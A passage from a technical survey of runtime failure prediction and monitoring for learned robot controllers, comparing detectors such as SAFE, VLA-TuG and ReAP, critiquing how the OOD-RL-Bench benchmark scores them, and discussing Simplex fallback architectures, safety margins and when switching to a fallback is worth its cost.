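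In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAFE more reliable under changed conditions. They added distracting objects to scenes or reworded the instructions, ran the VLA again, and included the new episodes in both the training and calibration data. On the real robot, they also used cluttered backgrounds and new objects. The final real-robot tests included new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions.

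The table gives the F1 score averaged over nine threshold settings, some of them very strict. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

| Test | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

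SAFECAST beat SAFE in every test. But most real-robot episodes ended in failure, so a rule that always predicts failure also scores well, and with π0 it scored far better than SAFECAST. The best single threshold may do better than these averages. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes, and that performance may still fall under changes unlike those they added.

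### Finding the moment of failure

SAFE labels every step of a failed episode as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the classifier learns to treat the grasp as a sign of failure.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this without requiring anyone to mark the moment of failure. Its training rule penalizes the network unless the highest score in a failed episode exceeds the highest score in a successful one by a set margin. The high score can occur anywhere in the failed episode. A second rule finds the step where the score rises most sharply and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

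The table compares the detectors' balanced accuracy on tasks included in their training ("seen") and tasks left out of it ("unseen"). The novelty detector uses the Mahalanobis distance on the VLA's features. Park and colleagues extended this method to use examples of failure too.

| Controller and tasks | Novelty, seen / unseen | SAFE, seen / unseen | Hide-and-Seek, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
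| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.670 / 0.513 | 0.823 / 0.775 | 0.852 / 0.834 |
| π0, simulation | 0.788 / 0.634 | 0.870 / 0.801 | 0.885 / 0.892 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.637 / 0.611 | 0.788 / 0.641 | 0.856 / 0.713 |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 0.683 / 0.681 | 0.992 / 0.797 | 0.966 / 0.914 |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 0.779 / 0.630 | 0.784 / 0.878 | 0.968 / 0.972 |

With OpenVLA, the novelty detector was barely better than chance on unseen tasks, presumably because a new task makes the features unusual whether or not the robot succeeds. Hide-and-Seek did much better, though its accuracy also fell on the unseen tasks in the third row.

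High balanced accuracy does not show that the alarm came in time. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a failure as caught only if the alarm sounds no later than the mistake. They used Gemini, a language model, to mark when each mistake became apparent in the videos. From each failed episode, they trained their classifier, VLA-TuG, only on the part before that moment. They argue that the classifier would otherwise learn to recognize episodes that have already failed instead of those about to fail.

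The score is the average share of failures caught in time as the false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 40%. A perfect predictor would get 100%, and one that flagged episodes at random at the start would get 20%. On test tasks that required a skill absent from the classifier's training, such as pushing a button, VLA-TuG scored 39% and the recurrent version of SAFE scored 30%. The Mahalanobis distance scored 71% on seen tasks but 16% on these. On a real robot with one task left out, VLA-TuG scored 26% and SAFE 25%, so neither gave much useful warning.

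Detectors that use only the planned actions did poorly by this standard. STAC, FailureSpot and *ActProbe* (2026) scored between 14% and 29% on unseen tasks in the largest simulated test set. Perhaps plans often become erratic only after the robot has made the mistake.

### Bounding missed failures as well

Because Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate on failures as well as successes, they can limit both false alarms and missed failures. They search for a threshold at which, with 90% confidence, the false-alarm rate is at most α and the share of failures caught in time is at least β. If the data don't support any such threshold, the method reports that none was found.

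The method was tested in 14 runs with different training and test tasks. It found no threshold in 4 to 7 of them, depending on the target. In the remaining runs, both limits always held on new episodes of seen tasks. On unseen tasks, which the theoretical guarantee does not cover, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of these runs and the detection limit in 57% to 90%.

An ordinary conformal threshold always exists, but it met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs on seen tasks and at most 21% on unseen ones. The result on seen tasks is consistent with the theory, because a conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. An operator with only one calibration set may prefer the stricter method, even though it sometimes returns no threshold.

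### Value and progress estimates

A value function can also serve as a failure predictor. If the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the value of a state is the probability of success from that state. A monitor can raise an alarm when this probability falls below a chosen level. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses value estimates to choose a sequence of skills before the robot moves. The product of the skills' values approximates the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, so two skills with values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

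Training a value estimate requires rewards or recorded outcomes. A correct estimate also satisfies the Bellman equation, which here means that its current value equals the average of its possible next values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a value of 0.8 is consistent with an even chance of moving to 0.9 or 0.7. Engineers can check this consistency from one step to the next.

These estimates can become wrong without warning when the dynamics change. A value function trained on the warehouse robot's dry floor rates the on-track state the same on a wet floor, because the robot's reading is the same. The estimate falls only after the robot has slipped. The estimate can also reflect the wrong goal, as the critic's predictions did in CoinRun.

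### Forecasting the result of a planned action

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of the scene that the planned action would produce, because the current scene may still look fine when the controller has already planned an action that will knock over a cup.

The monitor is trained in two stages on successful and failed episodes. First, a detector learns to assign a risk to each camera image. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful episode and rises steadily from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last in a failed one. Then a second network, the predictor, learns to take the planned actions and the detector's internal summary of the current scene, and forecast what that summary will be after the robot has carried out the actions. The detector's final layer converts this forecast into a risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the forecast risk exceeds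 its own conformal threshold.

With OpenVLA in simulation, the detector alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.744, the predictor alone 0.764, and the two together 0.770. Combining them mainly made alarms earlier. The average alarm came 33% of the way through a failed episode, compared with 45% for the detector alone and 41% for the predictor alone, counting a missed failure as 100%. FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy in the same test, 0.808, but its average alarm came 81% of the way through.

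The predictor uses the planned actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another episode of the same task, its accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. Forecasting also takes little time. On a real robot controlled by π0.5, it added 14 milliseconds to the 67 the controller takes to make each plan, for a total of 81, compared with 224 when using STAC's repeated sampling.

ReAP forecasts outcomes using the dynamics it learned from its training episodes. If a motor weakens and the arm can no longer lift the cup, the predictor still forecasts a lifted cup and a low risk. ReAP does not compare that forecast with what happens next, as a monitor for changed dynamics would, so it would have to rely on its detector detecting that something had gone wrong in the scene.

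### Does combining signals beat novelty alone?

Two groups tested novelty and a signal from the planned actions, both separately and together. FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals are present. Seligmann and colleagues' VLA-FAIL raises one for either a large Mahalanobis distance in the VLA's last layer or persistent disagreement between overlapping plans. VLA-FAIL is fast enough to run on the robot because it uses single plans instead of the batches that STAC samples, and its training requires no examples of failure.

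For VLA-FAIL, the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how often alarms are correct as the threshold loosens to catch more failures. A perfect score is 1. The real-robot figures are averages over six tasks and two controllers.

| Test | Novelty alone | Action signal alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, five tasks (balanced accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
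| VLA-FAIL, real robots | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| VLA-FAIL, simulation, X-VLA | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| VLA-FAIL, simulation, π0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The combination beat novelty alone in every row, but the action signal alone beat the combination in the three VLA-FAIL rows. Seligmann and colleagues still favour the combination because it is more reliable from task to task. Novelty often detected more failures when plans disagreed little, as when a robot kept retrying the same failed grasp. Novelty also tended to raise alarms earlier. On a measure that penalizes delay, where lower is better, the combination scored 0.18 with X-VLA in simulation, compared with 0.20 for novelty and 0.27 for plan consistency.

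Whether to require both signals or only one depends on how harmful missed failures and false alarms would be. When Römer and colleagues let either signal alone trigger an alarm in FIPER, it caught at least 93% of failures but also flagged more than half of the successes, whichever threshold they used. Neither rule detects a failure if both signals stay normal. Seligmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that ignores its instruction and confidently does something else.

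### Few tests change the physics

Nearly all the changes in these experiments affect what the robot sees, what it is told or which task it attempts. Agia and colleagues varied the size, shape and position of objects. Rajaprakash and colleagues varied scenes, wording, objects and starting positions, and the tests of Hide-and-Seek and VLA-TuG held out whole tasks. New objects may also differ in weight or grip, but none of these tests isolates that effect. Römer and colleagues came closest to deliberately changing the physics, in a task where a robot folds a rope into a pretzel. They turned the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends, but they also changed its starting shape.

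In simulation, *RoboAda* (2026) makes all movable objects 100 or 200 times as heavy without changing their appearance. Other tests delay the robot's commands by six control steps, add a payload of 35 newtons, reduce the arm's stiffness or age its joints so that friction changes. RoboAda corrects the commands of a controller with fixed weights and does not predict failure, but the same episodes would make a good physical test for failure predictors.

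Results on visual changes may not carry over to changes in an object's weight. A heavy bowl produces the same first image as a light one, so novelty scores and hidden-state classifiers have nothing to detect until the arm lags or the bowl slips. Plan consistency might react sooner, because the controller has to replan from a position that differs from the one it planned to reach. A transition model that compares the commanded motion with the actual one should detect the extra weight as soon as the arm starts to lift.

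### From failed episodes to a loss of competence

Suppose a robot arm normally fails in 10% of episodes, and its predictor flags 90% of failures and 10% of successes. In 100 normal episodes, it flags 9 failures and 9 successes, so half of its alarms are false. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula. If q is the failure rate, the probability that a flagged episode will fail is at least

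qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)α),

provided that the limits α and β hold. The same predictor's alarms are therefore less trustworthy on a good controller than on a bad one.

A single alarm, even a correct one, doesn't show a lasting decline, so the operator has to pool many episodes. At the normal failure rate of 10%, the predictor flags 18% of episodes. If the failure rate triples to 30%, it flags 34%. Over 50 independent episodes, a rule that reports a decline after 15 or more alarms would wrongly report one about 3% of the time and would detect the tripled failure rate about three times in four. If the operator can observe the actual outcomes, counting failures works better than counting alarms. A rule that reports a decline after 10 or more failures would wrongly report one 2% of the time and would detect the tripled rate 96% of the time.

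Limits on both kinds of error also give a range for the failure rate. If a is the long-run share of episodes flagged, then

(a − α) / (1 − α) ≤ q ≤ a / β.

The lower limit corresponds to a predictor that flags every failure, and the upper limit to one that flags no successes. With α = 0.1, β = 0.8 and a = 0.34, the failure rate lies between 27% and 43%. If the operator accepts at most 20%, the controller has lost competence. Because a is an estimate, the operator should first put a lower confidence limit on it, for example with the sequential tests for outcomes.

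A failure predictor's alarms, like a learned judge's verdicts, become misleading if the predictor's errors change, for example under new lighting. The only way to tell whether performance has fallen is then to check whether the robot's attempts succeeded.

Stopping an episode in response to an alarm creates a further problem, because no one can then observe whether it would have failed. In the example, stopping every flagged episode leaves 82 of 100 normal episodes, of which one fails. After the failure rate has tripled, it leaves 66 of 100, of which three fail. The recorded failure rate would then be 4.5%, less than half the original 10%, even though the controller has become much worse.

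Where a failure would do little damage, one solution is to let a random fifth of the flagged episodes continue and count each of their outcomes five times. After the decline, an average of 6.8 of the 34 flagged episodes would continue, and 5.4 of those would fail. Counting each failure five times gives 27, and adding the three that the predictor missed gives 30 in 100, the true rate.

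## How monitors are scored, and what the scores leave out

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, tests eight detectors on the same nine faults and reports several scores for each detector. A detector can do very well on one score and badly on another. The benchmark records when each fault began but not whether the controller performed worse, so it can't measure how well a detector detects a loss of competence.

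### Nine faults in a simulated lander

The benchmark uses one fixed controller for LunarLander, with an average return of about 230, high enough to count as solving the task. The detectors learn from 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. Each fault has 20 test flights and always starts at step 166, which leaves 334 steps to detect it.

Mittag and colleagues add five of the faults, which affect only the readings, to recordings of finished flights. They apply the other four in the simulator during the flight, because these affect the engines or the craft's motion and editing a recording would misrepresent them. If someone edited the log of a normal flight to show the main engine stuck on, the recorded craft would still move as though the engine had followed the controller's commands. A transition model would detect the contradiction between the actions and the motion at once, but a detector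 that reads only the states would miss it. With a real stuck engine, the craft would leave its path, the controller would react to the new position, and the rest of the flight would be different.

The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false-alarm column is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured at the detector's own threshold, and a flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

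| Fault | Applied to | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensors dropping to zero | Recording | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sensor values shuffled over time | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| All readings shifted | Recording | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
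| Readings delayed | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Engine command sticks | Live flight | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Motion exaggerated | Live flight | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Motion exaggerated gradually | Live flight | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
| Motion exaggerated only when the main engine fires | Live flight | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

Several detectors caught the first four faults easily. The last fault was the hardest to detect, and PEDM, the ensemble of transition models, raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights.

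These figures also depend on how severe the faults are. In the test of exaggerated motion, PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when the simulator multiplied every change of state by 2.2, 0.826 when the factor was 1.6, and 0.608 when it was 1.15.

### A high AUROC with a late alarm

When the motion was exaggerated, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927, but its first alarm came an average of 297 steps after the fault began. The delay was due to the alarm threshold, which does not affect AUROC. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data.

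Suppose PEDM's prediction errors are normally about 1 during the descent but reach 10 at touchdown, which is hard to predict. A fault then triples the errors during the descent. Nearly every faulty step now scores higher than nearly every normal one, so the AUROC is close to 1. But the threshold is the largest normal error, 10, so the monitor raises no alarm until the craft reaches the ground. Collecting more normal data tends to raise the threshold, which makes this worse.

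The rule's advantage is that it rarely raises false alarms. If the engineers hold out 3,000 normal steps, a new normal step has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of scoring higher than all of them, or roughly one false alarm in six full-length flights. In their follow-up study on six tasks, Mittag and colleagues instead set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile. Its average delay was 12.5 steps, though the mix of faults was different. It also raised alarms on about one normal step in 20, so some of the quick detections may be luck, as with Danesh and Fern's monitors.

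Adjusting for the stage of the flight is better than simply lowering the threshold, because in the example an error of 3 is suspicious during the descent but normal at touchdown. This adjustment cut the average delay of Mittag and colleagues' own detector by about 16 steps.

Many studies report only how well a score ranks cases. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for a robot-arm controller. It adds that an evaluation for deployment must also measure false alarms, missed failures and usable lead time, with thresholds set on separate normal data.

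### Scores that rise without a fault

A detector's score can also drift during a normal flight, as in the touchdown example. If an evaluator compares scores from after a fault began with scores from before it, this drift can look like successful detection.

To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues took normal flights and labelled everything from step 166 onwards as faulty. Because these flights had no faults, a detector whose scores don't drift should have an AUROC of about 0.5. One detector, which measures how quickly the craft's path diverges from similar normal paths, reached 0.812. Five others, including PEDM, reached between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density had an AUROC of 0.376 because its scores tend to fall during a flight, so a before-and-after comparison would make it look worse than it is.

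Their solution is a matched-time comparison, which pairs each faulty flight with a normal flight started from the same random seed and compares the two flights' scores over the same steps. Drift raises both sets of scores, so it no longer counts as detection. With this change, the path-divergence detector's average AUROC over the nine faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539, almost chance, while PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874. All AUROCs in the table above are matched-time figures.

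After a live fault, the twin craft follow different paths, and one may still be flying when the other has landed. A detector that merely distinguishes flying from landed craft would then get some credit. Mittag and colleagues include such differences on purpose because they are consequences of the fault.

In the follow-up study, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect faults in entirely normal episodes when the evaluation used before-and-after labels. The choice of comparison also affected how much the transition models seemed to benefit from receiving the action as an input. The AUROC gain appeared to be 0.09 in a pilot study with one controller and no matched times, but it was 0.01 with matched times and ten controllers per task.

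### An injected fault may not reduce the return

Using matched times removes one source of error but doesn't change the labels. OOD-RL-Bench labels every step after a fault begins as abnormal, and Mittag and colleagues don't report returns under any of the faults.

Five of the faults were edited into recordings of completed flights, so they cannot have changed the return. The near-perfect results in the first four rows of the table therefore come from flights that went exactly as well as their normal counterparts. The same faults would probably reduce the return in a live flight, because the controller would act on the bad readings. Danesh and Fern measured such losses, but with different controllers and fault sizes.

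The four live faults may have reduced the return a lot or hardly at all. In the follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues set five levels of severity by how much a fault changes the data, measured, for example, by the distance between the faulty and normal states. They chose the levels before testing any detector, so they couldn't pick levels that favoured their own detector. But distance between states is a poor measure of harm. For example, the warehouse robot that drifts to the other half of its lane is in a different state but earns the same reward.

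Labelling by fault can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose a test has 100 normal episodes, 60 episodes with a harmless fault, and 40 with a harmful one. Monitor A gives a high score to every episode with a fault, and monitor B does so only for those with a harmful fault. Both give the same low score to all other episodes.

| An episode counts as abnormal if | AUROC of monitor A | AUROC of monitor B |
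|---|---|---|
| It contains a fault | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| The fault reduced the return | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The novelty monitor in the runway tests by Dario and colleagues resembles monitor A. It rejected 99.8% of the images with light random noise, although the network was right on 68% of them.

The detectors can also make the opposite error and miss a loss of performance, as one of the follow-up study's own checks shows. Mittag and colleagues changed only the recorded rewards. The scores of the fifteen transition detectors stayed exactly the same, because none of them uses rewards. A CUSUM monitor that does use them had an AUROC of 0.51 for the smallest change and 0.96 for the largest. The check was meant to confirm that no information leaks from the rewards into the detectors, but in a benchmark for competence, all fifteen would fail it.

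### An evaluation based on lost return

An evaluation of competence monitoring would begin by measuring how much harm each fault does. For each fault and severity, evaluators would run the controller live in many episodes, pair each with a matching fault-free episode, and average the difference in return. A fault at a given severity is harmful if the whole confidence interval for the average loss in return lies above the tolerance δ, and harmless if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes δ, evaluators should run more episodes or report the case separately.

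Twenty flights per fault would often be too few. Suppose the difference in return between twins has a standard deviation of 80 points. Twenty pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±35 points for the mean difference, and narrowing it to ±10 takes about 250 pairs. Running that many is practical in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

An alarm after a harmless change would count as a false alarm. The test set should include harmless changes that greatly alter the inputs, such as new paint, and harmful changes that leave the inputs familiar, such as a change of reward. It should also include some changes that make the task easier.

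Evaluators could plot the probability of an alarm against the loss in return. A good monitor's curve stays near zero up to the tolerated loss and rises steeply beyond it. Farid and colleagues drew this kind of graph for a drone flying among obstacles, with the change in expected cost on the horizontal axis.

Delay should also be measured in points lost rather than in steps. If a controller loses 6 points per step to a fault that takes 10 steps to detect, it has lost 60 points by the time of the alarm. If it loses 0.1 points per step and detection takes 200 steps, it has lost only 20, although the delay is twenty times as long.

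Adding up lost rewards can still underestimate the harm, because a falling craft may lose no points until it hits the ground. The return-difference identity suggests a better measure. Let V be the return that the controller can still expect under normal conditions from a given state, with the number of steps left treated as part of the state. The harm done by the time of the alarm is then

V(state when the fault began) − rewards earned since then − V(state at the alarm).

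Suppose that, when the fault began, a healthy lander would have earned another 200 points on average. By the time of the alarm, the faulty lander has earned 20, and a healthy one with the same position and speed would earn another 130 on average. The faulty lander has therefore lost 50 points, even if every reward looked ordinary. By the Bellman equation, this loss averages zero in normal flights, so good and bad luck cancel out over many flights. In a simulator, evaluators can estimate the 130-point figure by switching the fault off at the alarm and finishing the flight many times.

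This measures the harm before the alarm but not the benefit of raising it, which depends on what happens next. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include the response. They give the system one return for safety and another for progress on its mission:

- Safety gain is the average safety return with the monitor minus the average without it.
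- Residual hazard is the average safety return with error-free predictions minus the average with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the average mission return without the monitor minus the average with it.

The first two measures add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. Safety gain can be negative, for example if a false alarm makes a car brake hard in fast traffic. Ferreira and colleagues describe estimating such effects with simulations that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and count the accidents avoided and the unnecessary interventions. Dario and colleagues used a simplified form of the three measures in which each image is either right or wrong.

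### What existing benchmarks measure

The main tests of monitors for controllers cover parts of this evaluation:

| Test | What counts as abnormal | Use of return or cost | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Altered physics or images | To select changes that make the controller fail | Left out |
| Danesh and Fern | An injected fault | Reported for each change | None included |
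| Nasvytis and colleagues | Any change to the observations or dynamics | None in the scoring | Counted as abnormal |
| Mittag and colleagues | An injected fault | None reported | Not identified |
| Farid and colleagues | A higher expected cost | To label each change | Counted as normal |

None of these studies reports delay as the amount of harm done before the alarm. Farid and colleagues come closest to the full evaluation, and their count of attempts before an alarm is sometimes almost a measure of harm. In the bowl test on the real arm, for example, their formula implies that all three attempts before the alarm failed. But the changes they test last for whole episodes, so the tests can't measure how much damage a fault does within an episode before the alarm.

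Danesh and Fern report both returns and delays for the same faults, which provides much of the data needed to estimate the harm before each alarm. OOD-RL-Bench could measure this harm fairly easily for its live faults, because its flight records already include the reward at every step. The five faults that were edited into recordings would have to be run live.

Supervised learning is somewhat ahead in this respect. For example, Nguyen and colleagues counted an alarm as an error if the hospital data had changed but the model's accuracy had not fallen much.

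### When changes are rare

In a matched-time comparison, half of the steps come from faulty flights. Faults may be far rarer in real use, in which case a much larger share of alarms would be false at the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a change, and a monitor detects 90% of changes and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. In 100,000 episodes, it raises 90 correct alarms for the 100 changes and 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 episodes, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common changes are.

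If a quarter of the changes are harmful and the monitor detects harmless ones equally well, only 2% of alarms indicate a loss of competence. A benchmark that labels cases by whether a fault is present would still report a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

For half of the alarms to indicate a real change, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. If a monitor raises no alarm in 20 independent normal episodes, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 normal episodes without an alarm.

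Waiting for a second alarm helps if the change persists. With the original figures, and if false alarms in successive episodes are independent, two alarms in a row indicate a real change about 89% of the time. However, waiting means flying another episode with a possible fault. A second alarm also doesn't establish that the change is harmful, because a harmless change, such as new paint on the walls, will persist into the next episode as well.

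## What an alarm should trigger in deployment

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what the machine does when an alarm sounds. A false alarm does little harm if it makes a warehouse robot slow down for ten seconds, but if the robot stops in an aisle, it may block every robot behind it. Hodge and colleagues therefore want engineers to settle the response before deployment, in an "update strategy" that covers the immediate action, how staff will assess the alert's impact, and how they will correct the problem.

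### Matching the response to the alarm

After an alarm, the machine can carry on while the monitor records more data, or it can slow down, hand control to a fallback controller or a person, or stop. Engineers can later diagnose the cause, repair the machine, or adapt or retrain the controller.

| Alarm | Immediate action | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Slow down, record more data | Check how the task went |
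| Changed dynamics | Slow down, leave more room for recovery | Look for a damaged part and measure performance |
| Predicted failure | Stop the attempt or hand over control | Add the case to the failure statistics |
| Measured decline | Withdraw the machine or restrict its tasks | Find the cause, then repair or retrain |

An unfamiliar input or a change in the dynamics doesn't necessarily mean that the controller is doing badly, so the first response should require few resources and be easy to reverse. A predicted failure is more urgent but concerns only the present attempt. A robot arm that is about to drop a plate should stop, but one such alarm is no reason to retrain it. Only a measured decline in performance is direct evidence of lost competence, and it can justify the most resource-intensive responses.

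Stopping is not safe for every machine. A ground vehicle or a hovering aircraft can come to rest somewhere safe, but a fixed-wing aircraft may have to circle and a spacecraft may have to enter a safe orbit (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

Handing over to a person works only if that person can react in time. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016, in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and two radio calls from the instructor had no effect. As the instructor called a third time, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same problem arises when a learned controller hands over to a distracted supervisor.

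Engineers should diagnose a fall in return before retraining the controller, because the fall alone doesn't identify its cause. In a fleet, a decline in one drone suggests a hardware fault, while a decline in all of them suggests a problem with the controller, the task or the weather. If the cause is the training data rather than a mechanical fault such as a worn gearbox, a method in Agia's dissertation can estimate which demonstrations contributed most to a robot's failures, so that engineers can remove them.

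### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for handing over control automatically is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler controller that engineers have analysed and trust, and logic that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for learned controllers because testing and verification before deployment can't cover every situation a controller will meet.

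The switching logic has to act while the trusted controller can still recover. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has broken no safety rule because it hasn't hit anything, but no controller could stop it in time. Simplex must therefore keep the machine within its recoverable states, which are a smaller set than the states that break no rule.

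Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Twenty times a second, it goes through these steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a speed and a rate of turn.
2. The switching logic predicts where this action would take the robot.
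3. It checks whether a trusted controller could return the robot to the path from there without ever leaving the 1 m limit. Engineers have calculated these recoverable regions in advance for different path curvatures.
4. If the check succeeds, the robot carries out the proposed action.
5. If it fails, the trusted controller takes over. The robot should still be in a recoverable state, because the previous check succeeded.
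6. The untrusted controller regains control once the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path.

Calculating the regions for one trusted controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The checks during driving averaged 0.03 milliseconds and took at most 4.1, out of the 50 milliseconds available.

The stricter condition for handing back control keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly at the boundary. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead avoids abrupt handovers by using a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. But Jäger and colleagues warn that blended commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command may steer straight into it.

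Simplex checks whether the machine can still recover, not whether the controller performs well. A delivery robot that takes twice as long as before might stay close to its path all day and never trigger a switch to the fallback. The number of switches per trip is still useful evidence of performance. If it rises from one to five, the operator can apply the tests for falling performance to that count.

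### Detection delay and the safety margin

Suppose the drone from the opening section flies towards a wall at speed v, and its fallback can brake at a rate a. It needs v²/(2a) to stop. If a monitor takes τ seconds to detect a fault, the drone travels another vτ before it starts to brake, so the margin must be at least

vτ + v²/(2a).

At 5 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², stopping takes 2.5 m. In the earlier example of a weak motor, CUSUM took 0.16 seconds to raise an alarm with a threshold of 5 and 0.30 seconds with a threshold of 10. Adding the distance travelled during these delays gives margins of 3.3 m and 4.0 m. The extra 0.7 m allows the higher threshold, which makes false alarms far rarer.

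Slowing down gives the monitor more time. At 2.5 m/s the drone can stop in about 0.6 m, so a 4 m margin leaves 1.35 seconds for detection, compared with 0.30 seconds at 5 m/s. An early alarm that only halves the speed can therefore leave enough time for a slower, more reliable test.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin, which is to shrink the recoverable region according to how fast the state can change and how long one time step lasts. If the switching logic depends on a monitor that needs many steps to detect a fault, the margin must cover the whole delay.

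These calculations also assume that the fallback works as well after a fault as before it. If the fault reduces the drone's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², stopping takes 3.1 m instead of 2.5 m. With the 3.3 m margin and a delay of 0.16 seconds, the drone then hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s, even though the monitor and the fallback both work as designed.

Jäger and colleagues' experiments show how much a wrong model can matter. In 4,000 simulated runs where the simulator matched their model, they reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds. Predicting one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of its path. They then repeated the fault tests on circular paths in a simulator with wheel slip, which the model lacked, and on the real robot. The table gives the largest distance from the path.

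| Look-ahead | Simulator with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Only the longest look-ahead kept the real robot within 1 m in every test, but it also makes the fallback take over sooner, so the untrusted controller drives less. Jäger and colleagues found this value by trial, so their mathematical guarantee doesn't cover it. They suggest including wheel slip and motor delays in the original analysis instead.

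### When the fallback is out of date

A fallback may depend more on the machine's original dynamics than the learned controller does. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that engineers design the classic Simplex safety controller from a linear approximation of the machine, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A learned controller trained under many conditions, as RAPTOR was, might handle a damaged propeller better than a fallback tuned for four undamaged ones. Switching to the fallback after a dynamics alarm could then worsen control.

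One remedy is a fallback controller that adapts. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes L1-Simplex, whose trusted controller estimates how far the dynamics have departed from its model and compensates, within limits set in advance. In *SL1-Simplex* (2020), when a car leaves its safety envelope in an unforeseen environment, the fallback learns a new model of the car from recent data. The paper reports tests on AutoRally, a self-driving research vehicle. However, a fallback that learns is harder to verify.

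A simpler precaution is to calculate the recoverable region for the weakest motors and most slippery floor the operator expects. The fallback should also work differently from the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components often share design faults, so a second network trained on the same data may well fail in the same situation.

### When a switch is worth its cost

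Let P be the probability that an alarm is true, H the harm that switching would then avoid, and C the cost of a needless switch. Switching is worthwhile on average when

P × H > (1 − P) × C.

If only 8.3% of alarms are true, as in the earlier example of rare changes, H must be at least 11 times C (0.917/0.083 ≈ 11). H is only the harm that the switch avoids, which can be much less than the total harm. If the alarm comes too late, or the fallback can't handle the new dynamics either, H is small even when the failure is severe.

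Each possible response has its own H and C. The following figures are invented and in arbitrary units:

| Response | Harm avoided (H) | Cost if needless (C) | Average benefit, P = 8.3% | Average benefit, P = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | 300 | 10 | 16 | 145 |
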